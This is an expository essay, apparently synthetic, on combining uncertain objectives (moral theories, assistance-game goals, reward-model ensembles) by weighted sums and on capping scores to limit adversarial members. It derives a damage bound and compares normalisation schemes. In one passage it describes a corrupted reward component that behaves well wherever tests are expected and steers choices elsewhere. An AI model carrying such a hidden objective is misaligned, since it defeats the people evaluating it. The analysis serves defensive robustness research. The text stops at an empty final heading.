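# Capping each objective to limit the damage from adversarial members of a mixture of value hypotheses

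## Mixtures of value hypotheses and how one member can take over

An agent choosing between options is often unsure which standard to rank them by. A person may be torn between two moral theories, a household robot may have several guesses about what its owner wants, and a company training a chatbot may have several automatic graders that disagree. A common approach is to keep all the candidate standards, give each a weight, and pick the option with the highest weighted total score. Each candidate is a value hypothesis, meaning a function that scores the options and might be the right one. The set of candidates, with weights that add up to one, is a mixture.

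A known weakness of mixtures is that the weights limit how much each hypothesis counts per unit of score, but nothing limits the size of the scores. If a mistake or a hostile party makes one hypothesis assign enormous scores, that hypothesis can determine the choice even with a weight of one in a thousand. The simplest defence is a cap, an upper and a lower limit on the scores that each hypothesis can give.

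### Utility functions and the weighted sum

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an agent does not know which outcome an option will lead to, it calculates the option's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A gives a partial cure. One of drugs B and C gives a perfect cure and the other kills the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 90 for the partial cure, 100 for the perfect cure and -100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and the other two have 0, so the doctor should prescribe A.

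If we multiply all three utilities by a thousand, or add five to each, the doctor still prescribes A, because the step from death to a partial cure is still 19 times as large as the step from a partial to a perfect cure. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out a theorem that if preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function reproduces them, and that function is unique only up to a positive scale and a shift. So the absolute size of a utility function's numbers has no meaning when the function is considered on its own.

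In a mixture the size suddenly means a great deal. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the hypotheses and w₁, …, wₙ for their weights. The agent picks the option x with the highest value of

M(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Adding a constant to one hypothesis's scores adds the same amount to every option's total, so the choice doesn't change. Multiplying the scores by a thousand leaves the hypothesis's preferences unchanged but has the same effect as multiplying its weight by a thousand. A statement like "this theory has a weight of 1%" is therefore incomplete without the scale of the theory's scores.

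The sum is itself a utility function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that planning for the expected value over many possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean, so the agent ignores the uncertainty it represents. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimises hard for it. The online essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* concludes that the law still applies to a weighted average of imperfect proxies, because the average is another imperfect proxy. The essay adds that a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis off against the others, but does not reserve a share of the outcome for it. In the worst case, the correct hypothesis needs more than half the weight to be sure of any consideration. A reply below the essay objects that this holds only if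 the true utility is roughly linear in resources, and that losses will be smaller if that utility falls steeply whenever something important runs short.

### Where mixtures come from

The oldest literature concerns moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a version of the weighted sum as the default way to act when unsure about ethics. The weight is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that a theory is correct, and the score is the strength of the reasons for an option according to that theory. But moral theories have no common unit. Suppose someone splits their credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that prohibits killing, and can save five people by killing one. Whether they should kill depends on whether four net deaths under utilitarianism are worse than one broken prohibition under the other theory, and neither theory provides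 a way to compare them.

Other mixtures consist of hypotheses about what people want. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share a goal but only the human knows it, so the machine has to infer the goal from what the human does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant of this kind for the building game Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target structures. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot holds a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each human action. The scale problem hardly arises here because researchers fix the reward scale in advance. In the Minecraft game, a correct block placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one -1, whichever structure turns out to be the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes a reward between 0 and 1 for every possible preference,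 which is a cap, but one chosen for modelling convenience rather than to guard against an attacker.

The remaining case is the reward-model ensemble, which is used to train language models. A reward model is a network that learns from human or AI judgments of responses to give new responses a numerical score. During training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one signal.

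*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a standard way to combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and format. This uses the same arithmetic as a mixture of value hypotheses and has the same weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that high-variance rewards dominate such a sum. It also reports an argument that only the order of a reward model's scores is reliable, because the model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses. On this argument, a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in quality for some responses and no difference for others.

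### The firefighter robot

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a case in which the scale determines a robot's choice. A firefighting robot is in a smoke-filled hallway, and human firefighters will need about five minutes to reach it. It has time for only one room. It can see a collapsed person in a burning room through an open door on the right. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside.

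The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. Its version of deontology, an ethics of duties, imposes a near-absolute obligation towards a person in visible danger, so it favours the right room. Utilitarianism has a weight of 0.99 and deontology 0.01.

| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, original scores | -1 | -10,000 | -100.99 |
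| Right room, original scores | -2 | -1,000 | -11.98 |
| Left room, rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Right room, rescaled to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

On the original scores, the robot goes right. The left room scores 1 point higher under utilitarianism, which becomes 0.99 after weighting. The right room scores 9,000 points higher under deontology, which becomes 90 after multiplying by deontology's weight of 0.01. The robot would still go right with any weight on deontology above 1/9,001.

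In the lower half of the table, each theory's worse option scores 0 and its better option scores 1, which is called range normalisation. Neither theory's ranking has changed, but the robot now goes left, because left has a weighted total of 0.99 and the other option has 0.01. With only two options, this is equivalent to a weighted vote between the theories.

Szabo and colleagues do not rescale the theories this way, and they would object to doing so. They assume that the two theories already share a scale, so that deontology's large numbers reflect the force of its obligations, and they say that such differences cannot simply be "normalised away". If that assumption is right, rescaling discards real moral information. But if nobody can justify the shared scale, the factor of 9,000 is an accident of how someone wrote the theory down, and it is hard to see why it should affect where the robot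 goes.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the word fanaticism for this kind of control, in which a hypothesis with a low weight settles the choice because of the very high stakes it assigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version. A way of choosing is fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough that the small chance of the prize beats the sure good (with a matching condition for harms). In a mixture with two members the condition is easy to write down. A member with weight w that favours one option by D points defeats a member with weight 1 − w that favours the other by d points whenever

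D > d(1 − w)/w.

A member with a weight of 0.01 needs a gap 99 times as large as its rival's, and a member with a weight of 0.001 needs one 999 times as large. Szabo and colleagues prove that, for the weighted sum, no weight above zero is small enough to be safe if D has no limit.

Infinite scores cause an even worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives lying a score of +9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The weighted sum for lying is minus infinity, as it would be with any positive credence in the absolutist theory. He should presumably also give some tiny credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then score minus infinity, and the method cannot rank them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this breaks the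 weighted sum. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, which has no wholly satisfactory solution there either.

Still, a minority view should sometimes decide the outcome, because people use a weighted sum so that stakes count. Someone who thinks it 49% likely that an animal species has moral standing should hesitate to inflict massive harm on it for a trivial human benefit, even though the most probable view permits it. Szabo and colleagues also set aside tie-breaking cases. If two theories of equal weight pull in opposite directions with equal strength, a third theory with a weight of about 0.01 will decide, which seems reasonable. Fanaticism is dangerous in a mixture with untrusted members because a member can easily invent high stakes, and the numbers look the same as they would if the stakes were real.

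### Three ways for a member to be bad

An adversarial component is a member whose scores are corrupt, or whose author chose them to steer the outcome against the honest members. It can do harm in three ways, which a cap does not limit equally. In the examples below, the honest members agree on a score u between 0 and 1 for each option and together hold 0.9 of the weight, while the adversarial member holds 0.1.

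A member's scores can exaggerate the stakes by being far too extreme, even if its ranking is a respectable minority view, like the robot's deontology. A cap addresses this directly by raising a score of -10,000 to the lower limit.

A member can also reverse the right ranking. If it stays within the limits and reports 1 − u for every option, the mixture is 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), or 0.8u + 0.1, which ranks the options exactly as u does. The reversed member cancels an equal amount of honest weight, which could tip a close decision if the honest members ranked the options differently. Without a cap, the same member could report −10u. The mixture would then be 0.9u − u, or −0.1u, and the agent would pick the worst option available. The cap doesn't correct the reversed ranking, but it stops the member from amplifying it.

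The third possibility is a member that is accurate except on the options its author wants the agent to choose. Suppose the honest score is 0.60 for option A and 0.56 for option B. The bad member gives A its true score of 0.60 but gives B a 1. A then totals 0.60 and B totals 0.604, so the agent picks B. The manipulation never shows up as a violation of the cap because every score is within the limits, though the cap does restrict how bad B can be and still win.

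Such a member is also hard to find by testing because it agrees with the honest members wherever its author expects a test. Learning from evidence may not help either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that two reward functions which produce similar behaviour in the training environment should count as equally likely. This rule is sensible for honest candidates, but it also means that a hypothesis that leads to bad behaviour only outside the training environment keeps its full weight.

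### Errors and adversaries

The same paper contains an example of a similar but innocent error. An engineer designs a robot's reward for a world of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot then meets lava, which she never considered. Her reward function is right on the terrain she planned for and meaningless elsewhere, much like the selective member above, but nobody introduced the error deliberately. The reward on lava is arbitrary, so it may make lava look good or bad. The error also does not depend on how the robot combines its hypotheses, so replacing the mean with a median would leave the scores on lava unchanged.

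An adversary who knows the weights, the cap and the combination rule can look for an option that the honest members rate almost as highly as the best one, then score it just high enough to make it win. The adversary can also adjust its scores if the designers change the rule. Several adversarial members can coordinate, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* treats this as a game theory problem and suggests that a defence may need some randomness in the agent's choice, which a plain weighted sum does not have. A combination rule that copes well with a collection of past mistakes may therefore cope much less well with an adversary who knows the rule.

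### What the designer has to decide

The first step is to define the threat, since everything else depends on it. This means establishing how much of the total weight an adversary could control and whether it can see the other members' scores before choosing its own. A mixture of ten equally weighted members, one of them corrupt, poses a very different problem from a mixture of a thousand hypotheses that anyone can add to.

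The members need a common scale on which to set the cap. Choosing one means deciding what to equalise (the range or variance of the scores, for instance) and over which set of options. A tight cap limits an adversary's influence more, but it also reduces real differences in score between very good and merely good options.

Scores can also be combined with rules other than a weighted sum. A median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores, responds less to outliers, and a minimum protects whichever member is worst off. But these rules can bring back problems that the sum avoids. Adding a constant to one candidate reward does not affect which plan has the highest weighted sum, but it mattered when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among the candidates, so they had to choose a reference point at which all the candidates would agree.

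The result still has to be checked, and a quick test is to remove each member in turn and see whether the choice changes. With the firefighter robot's original scores, removing deontology changes the choice from the room on the right to the one on the left, which shows that a member with 1% of the weight determined the choice. The test also flags harmless tie-breakers, so a person still has to look at how strongly the remaining members preferred the other option.

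## What a cap on each objective guarantees

Capping every member of a mixture ensures that the weighted sum exists, which it might not when an agent has infinitely many possibilities to add up. The cap also limits how much the honest members can lose because of the adversarial ones, and a designer can calculate this limit from the weights.

### Unlimited scores without an adversary

An agent that considers infinitely many possibilities calculates expected utility as an infinite sum, which may have no defined value. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent whose environment takes in a number and returns another. After trying a few inputs, the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function (any rule a computer program could carry out) that fits the results. The probabilities may shrink from one program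 to the next, but they must stay above some positive computable function. Solomonoff's prior, which favours shorter programs and is standard in the theory of ideal agents, meets this condition. The paper proves that a computable utility function gives such an agent well-defined expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded.

The proof compares how fast the probabilities shrink with how fast the utilities can grow. Number all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the input the agent is considering. No computable function can stay above B. If some computable F did, a program could look up its own number p and output F(p). That program is one of the first p, so B(p) would be at least F(p), a contradiction.

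Next, de Blanc turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces every result so far. On a new input, it runs the program, takes the output as a target, and searches for an outcome whose utility is at least that far from zero, which always exists because the utilities are unbounded. A computable function can track how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses shrink, but the utilities grow like B. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility larger in size than one divided by their probability. Each of them changes the sum by at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

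A comment on Paul Christiano's essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows this more quickly. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 points, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Every prize adds 1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. A program can set up such a game for any unbounded computable utility function by drawing a target at random and searching through outcomes until it finds one whose utility reaches the target. An agent that gives some weight to every program must therefore give some weight to this game.

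A cap removes this difficulty. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, each hypothesis adds at most its own probability to the sum, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is at most 1. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, then lists other solutions. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility function could be uncomputable or depend on something other than its perceptions. But de Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

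Christiano's own argument, which doesn't involve computers or even utility functions, starts with a poor outcome X₀ and a series X₁, X₂, X₄, … in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. An even chance of X₂ or X₀ is then better than X₁ for certain, and so on up the series. He then considers a lottery with a 1/2 chance of X₀, 1/4 of X₁, 1/8 of X₂, 1/16 of X₄, and so on. If we replace each prize, including X₀, with an even chance of X₀ or the next prize up, every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery ought to be better. But the new lottery gives each outcome exactly the same chance as the old one.

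Several readers replied that unbounded utilities are harmless as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, and Christiano agrees that the proof assumes preferences over every possible lottery. The reply may well work for one honest utility function, but it's much less convincing for a mixture with a hostile member, because after the designer sets that member's weight, the adversary can choose a score large enough to offset a low weight.

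These results matter less for a mixture of ten reward models, where the sum always exists if the scores are finite. They apply when the list of hypotheses is infinite, or when each member's score is itself an expected value over possible futures. In the second case, a single member with an undefined expected utility leaves the whole sum undefined, however small its weight. A cap can guarantee that the sum exists and still be too loose to limit an adversarial member's influence. Limits of plus and minus a million would make every sum converge, but an adversarial member with 1% of the weight could still override honest members whose scores run from 0 to 1. To prevent that, the adversary's range has to be comparable with the honest members' range.

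### The damage bound

Let e be the total weight of all the adversarial members and A(x) their weighted average score for option x. Let H(x) be the weighted average score of the honest members, who have the remaining weight of 1 − e. Assume that every score lies between 0 and 1, which takes some work to arrange and is the subject of the next section. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

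M(x) = (1 − e)H(x) + eA(x).

Call the agent's choice y, and let x be the option that the honest members would have chosen on their own. Since the agent preferred y, we know that M(y) is at least M(x):

(1 − e)H(y) + eA(y) ≥ (1 − e)H(x) + eA(x).

Moving the honest terms to one side and the adversarial terms to the other gives

(1 − e)[H(x) − H(y)] ≤ e[A(y) − A(x)].

The bracket on the left is the loss to the honest average. The bracket on the right is at most 1, because the adversary can do no better than score y at 1 and x at 0. Dividing by 1 − e gives the damage bound:

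H(x) − H(y) ≤ e/(1 − e).

The right-hand side is the adversarial weight divided by the honest weight. If all members have equal weight, it is the number of adversarial members divided by the number of honest ones.

| Adversarial weight e | Largest loss to the honest average | Honest members per adversarial member, at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.0526 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 |
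| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When the adversarial weight e is one half, the bound equals the whole range of the scores, so it guarantees nothing. A designer who can tolerate a loss of d can keep e at or below d/(1 + d). For example, a tolerance of 0.1 allows about 9% of the weight to be adversarial.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the adversary chose its scores, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary saw every honest score first. It also holds if a hundred hostile members coordinated, since only their total weight and average score enter the calculation. The number of options doesn't matter either, which is useful when an optimiser searches through billions of them.

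No smaller bound would be correct. Suppose the adversary has a weight of 0.05 and there are two options. The honest average is 0.80 for the first and 0.748 for the second, and the adversary scores them 0 and 1. The first option totals 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.760. The second totals 0.95 × 0.748 + 0.05 = 0.7606, so it wins even though its honest average is 0.052 lower. If its honest average were 0.747, its total would fall to 0.7597 and the first option would win. The two options tie when their honest averages differ by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526, which is the bound the formula gives.

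An adversary that tries to avoid detection can do less damage. In the earlier example, the selective member with a weight of 0.1 gave option A its true score of 0.60 and exaggerated only option B. Its scores for the two options then differed by at most 0.4, so it could impose a loss of at most 0.1 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.044. It could have imposed a loss of 0.111 by scoring A at 0, but the disagreement would have been visible because the honest members rate A well.

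If the adversary's scores can span a range of R instead of 1, the same steps give a bound of eR/(1 − e). In the firefighter robot's original scores, deontology had a weight of 0.01 and a range of 9,000, so the bound on utilitarianism's loss was about 91 points. The two rooms differed by only 1 point under utilitarianism, so the bound did not rule out choosing the worse room.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, one can add theories with a total weight of at most k that then dictate the ranking. They prove that the weighted sum is k-fanatical for every k by adding a theory with such large gaps between its scores for different actions that it outweighs the rest. A cap prevents this. If the original theories score one action 1 and the other 0, new theories with less than half the total weight cannot reverse the order, so the capped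 sum is not k-fanatical for any k below one half. This guarantee is limited, because a rule counts as k-fanatical only if a small group can take over in every situation. Under the capped sum, a small group can still take over when the honest theories' scores for the actions are close together.

The derivation also assumes that a best option exists, which bounded utility does not guarantee. For example, if utility is 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button on day n and 0 for never pressing it, waiting another day is always better but waiting forever is worst, so no plan is optimal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, from rewards to more general utility functions. They proved that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that sufficiently distant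 events make little difference. In practice, a search rarely finds the exact optimum. If the agent chooses an option whose total is within δ of the highest possible, the damage bound becomes (e + δ)/(1 − e), which is only slightly higher when δ is small.

### How much was at stake

The damage bound is additive, so it limits the number of points lost and not the fraction. Suppose the adversary has a weight of 0.05 and the honest average runs from 0.90 for the worst option to 0.96 for the best. The adversary can make the agent choose an option with an honest average of 0.908. The loss of 0.052 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is 87% of the 0.06 difference between the best and worst options. If the honest averages had spanned only 0.05, the adversary could have made the agent choose any option.

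So a designer should compare e/(1 − e) with the spread of honest scores over the options the agent will actually face. A mixture safe for choosing between very different plans may be easy to manipulate when the plans are all fairly good. A small loss in capped units can also be a large loss in reality, depending on how the cap compresses the original scores.

Losses can also add up over time. If an agent makes a thousand separate choices and its score is the sum of a thousand capped scores, an adversary with 1% of the weight may be able to cause a loss of about 0.01 on each choice, or about 10 in total. Capping the score of the whole plan instead limits the total loss to 0.0101, but each step then accounts for a much smaller part of the range.

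### The true hypothesis and the one-half threshold

The bound protects the average of the honest members but not the correct hypothesis itself, because the other honest members can outweigh it even without an adversary.

Suppose a mixture contains ten honest hypotheses with equal weights, and all their scores are within the cap. The correct one scores plan A at 1 and plan B at 0. The other nine score A at 0.50 and B at 0.62. Plan A totals 0.55 and plan B totals 0.558, so the agent picks B. Compared with A, B raises the score on each of the other nine hypotheses by 0.12 but lowers the score on the correct one from the best possible to the worst.

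The cap's guarantee to the correct hypothesis has to allow for the possibility that every other hypothesis could be an opponent. If the correct hypothesis has weight w, the others have a total weight of 1 − w, and the damage bound becomes (1 − w)/w. This is 0.25 at a weight of 0.8 and 0.67 at a weight of 0.6. At a weight of one half or less, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

This is the one-half threshold from *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where Abram Demski presents it as a first-pass analysis and doesn't discuss caps. But the argument depends on caps, because without a common range even a hypothesis with 90% of the weight would not be safe. Demski was replying to Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) and to the idea that an agent can escape Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about the objective.

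An example from the discussion below the essay shows why uncertainty alone does not guarantee compromise. An agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that only paperclips have value and that only staples do. It could fill the universe with either, or with an object that works as both. If the dual-purpose object is so bulky that only 40% as many fit, it scores 0.4 under both hypotheses, so its expected score is also 0.4. Filling the universe with paperclips scores 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, for an expected score of 0.5, and the same is true of staples. The agent therefore makes only paperclips or only staples, and would prefer the dual-purpose object only if more than half as many fit.

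Stuart Armstrong, who made the reply about steep losses, thinks real values are not like this. People don't regard a world with plenty of friendship and no freedom as a fair exchange for the reverse. Armstrong's earlier essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* models such values. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and spending s on an ordinary variable brings it to a level equal to the square root of s. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff" and need 40 times as much spending to reach the same level.

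If the agent maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average over all 105 that matter, it spends something on the unknown variables but almost nothing on the stiff ones. If value is instead the lowest of the 105 variables, the agent still gambles that no stiff variable matters when there are only a few of them. With 40 stiff variables, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables together.

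The model can be read as a mixture in which each way of choosing 100 variables from 1,000 is a separate value hypothesis with a weight of less than one in 10¹³⁹. The correct hypothesis has far less than half the weight, but the agent's choices still score well under it because the same choice can cause losses under many hypotheses. Leaving one unknown variable at zero gives a score of zero under every hypothesis that includes it, and those hypotheses hold a tenth of the total weight. Leaving 40 at zero gives a score of zero under more than 98% of the weight.

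Demski accepted that the worst case needs further assumptions, but preferred to base them on how the agent learns its hypotheses rather than on resources. Hypotheses that have kept a reasonable weight are all attempts to generalise from the same data, so they should agree about a lot, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. The damage bound quantifies this. Suppose a group of hypotheses with total weight s includes the correct one, and every member scores within δ of it on both the best option and the one the agent picks. The group's average can lose at most (1 − s)/s, so the correct hypothesis can lose at most (1 − s)/s + 2δ. For example, if a group with 80% of the weight stays within 0.05 of the correct hypothesis, that hypothesis can lose at most 0.35, which is a useful guarantee even if its own weight is only 0.1.

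But the agreement has to hold for the option the agent picks. Demski points out in the same discussion that hypotheses fitted to the same feedback agree mainly about plans similar to those people have judged. They disagree more about unfamiliar plans, and there are many more of these, so a powerful search for a high total is likely to pick one. Demski concluded that the assumption about shared data didn't seem quite helpful enough.

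Armstrong's model has a similar gap when there is an adversary, because it treats every set of 100 variables as equally likely. A comment on Armstrong's later essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) compares the situation to driving through a minefield where the enemy knows which roads the driver is likely to take and lays the mines accordingly. Averaging over all possible layouts then gives the wrong answer, and the driver needs game theory.

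The threshold describes the worst case, and the average outcome can be much better. If the weights capture everything the agent could know about the correct objective, maximising the weighted sum is the best policy in expectation, even when no hypothesis has half the weight. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes this argument but explains why it offers little reassurance. An agent has to estimate the ideal weights, and maximising with that estimate makes it vulnerable to Goodhart's law again, this time through errors in the weights. In one of the team's simulations, the agent's estimates were accurate for safe actions and very noisy for unsafe ones. The highest estimates belonged mostly to unsafe actions, and the true value fell as the estimate became extreme. Giving a corrupt member more weight than it deserves is the same kind of error,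 so an agent that expects adversaries has reason to plan for the worst case.

### Why the cap needs a floor

The damage bound requires a floor on scores as well as a ceiling. Its derivation used the ceiling to limit A(y), the adversary's score for the winner, and the floor to limit A(x), its score for the option that should have won. If the adversary can give scores as low as −K, the largest loss becomes e(1 + K)/(1 − e), which grows without limit as K does.

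A member whose scores have no floor can veto any option. If its weight is 0.01, a score of −100 takes 1 point off an option's total, and the honest members can add at most 0.99, so the option loses to any alternative that the member scores at 0. By vetoing every option except one, the member can choose the winner without giving a high score.

The firefighter robot's scores were of this sort, since all four were negative. A ceiling of 0 would have changed none of them, and the robot would still have gone right. A floor of −2 would have raised both of deontology's scores to −2. The left room would then total −1.01 and the right room −2, so the robot would go left. The floor would also erase deontology's ranking of the two rooms, which is one of the drawbacks of capping.

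The convergence results have the same two-sided form. In the second paper, de Blanc shows that the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined if utility has no upper limit, and either minus infinity or undefined if utility has no lower limit. Removing either limit therefore makes policies impossible to compare.

A floor conflicts with some ways of building in steep losses. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong divides the things people may care about into those that add value steadily, those that any good future needs, and those that become disastrous below zero, such as suffering. The penalty for the disastrous kind grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 points at −10, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand could take 22 points off the total. If the hypothesis is correct, this is the caution we want, but a hostile member could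 copy the formula and have the same influence. With a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1, neither the correct hypothesis nor the hostile one could take off more than 0.001 at that weight. The caution in Armstrong's earlier model survives a floor because it comes from many hypotheses giving low scores at once, not from one very large penalty.

Demski mentions a weighted product as an alternative to the sum. The agent raises each hypothesis's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Reducing any score to zero makes the whole product zero, so it is never worth sacrificing one hypothesis completely for the others, and even a correct hypothesis with a tiny weight gets some consideration. An adversarial member gets the same protection and can veto an option by scoring it at 0. A weighted product ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, and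 the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so this effectively removes the floor again. Raising the lowest permitted score to 0.01 would restore it. An adversary with a weight of 0.05 could then reduce an option's product by at most about 21%, but the agent could again find it worthwhile to push the correct hypothesis down to its minimum.

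## Putting the objectives on a common capped scale

The damage bound assumes that every member's scores lie between 0 and 1, but the original scores rarely do. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), one theory's scores are in utils and another's are in micro-utils, so the second has far too much influence. A designer can cut scores off at fixed limits, or rescale each member based on the spread of its scores over some set of options, though not all rescaling methods produce a cap.

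### Five scales applied to one example

Below, r is a member's raw score for an option. Three of the scales also use the highest, lowest and mean of the member's scores over a chosen set of options, and their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

| Scale | New score | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard clip at a and b | (min(b, max(a, r)) − a)/(b − a) | 0 and 1 |
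| Saturating curve | 1/(1 + e^(−r/k)) | 0 and 1 |
| Range | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 0 and 1 over the chosen set |
| Mean-to-maximum | (r − mean)/(highest − mean) | 1 above, none below |
| Variance | (r − mean)/standard deviation | none |

The clip and the curve change a member's preferences. Clipping at 20, for instance, makes a member that scored two options 20 and 1,000 indifferent between them. The other three scales only shift and stretch the numbers, so the member ranks options and gambles as before. Economists use the name "relative utilitarianism" for range normalisation followed by addition. Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences.

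Suppose an agent has five options, A to E. An honest member, Steady, holds 0.8 of the weight, and two adversarial members, Spike and Veto, hold 0.1 each. Spike gives option E an enormous score, and Veto gives option A a terrible one.

| Option | Steady (0.8) | Spike (0.1) | Veto (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −1,000 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 500 | 0 |

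For the weighted totals below, the clip limits are −10 and 10, and the curve uses k = 10. The other scales use statistics computed from all five options.

| Scale | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −92 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 51.6 | E |
| Hard clip | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | A |
| Saturating curve | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.617 | 0.579 | 0.590 | B |
| Range | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
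| Mean-to-maximum | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.075 | −0.325 | −0.6 | B |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.88 | A |

Without a common scale, Spike makes the agent choose Steady's worst option. All five scales prevent that, but under two of them, mean-to-maximum and the curve, Veto still moves the agent from A to B. Mean-to-maximum does not limit how far a score can fall below the mean, so Veto's two scores are 5 points apart while Steady's best and worst are only 2 apart. The curve puts all of Steady's scores between 0.55 and 0.73, but each adversary's scores still span half of the full range.

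The clip works here only because its limits suit Steady's scores. With limits of −100 and 100, Steady's scores would take up 4% of the range and the agent would choose E again. The choice of rescaling method matters because the three members' scores have such different shapes. Armstrong notes that when two hypotheses are exactly symmetric, all the standard normalisations give the same recommendation.

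### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge scales by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They conclude that variance normalisation is the best of the statistical methods. One objection to equal say is that some theories have more at stake.

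Their case against range normalisation involves a woman with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism that ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Range normalisation makes the gap between lying and not lying under the ban as large as the gap between the best and worst utilitarian outcomes. If the family has four members and each life counts as one unit, saving them is worth 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range, so the ban outweighs saving them by a factor of about 50 million, even after weighting by credence. This happens because the ban puts almost every option at one of two levels, so any decision about lying uses its full range, while hardly any real decision uses much of the utilitarian range. Variance normalisation reduces the imbalance because a theory with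 many options at both extremes has a high variance, which shrinks its scores.

They also give two formal arguments. The geometric one treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest one gives every option the theory's mean score, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. If we instead define the distance between two theories as their largest disagreement about any one option, equal influence requires equal ranges. That seems the better measure when a member may be hostile, because an adversary only has to get one option chosen.

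The other argument comes from voting theory. If someone's credence in a theory rises slightly, the chance that this flips the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the theory's scores for them. By the theory's own standard, the benefit of the flip is that same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. The proof assumes we know nothing in advance about which options the other theories will favour. An adversary who has seen the other members' scores knows which options are close, so this average is a poor guide to how much harm the adversary can do.

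### A single spike defeats variance normalisation

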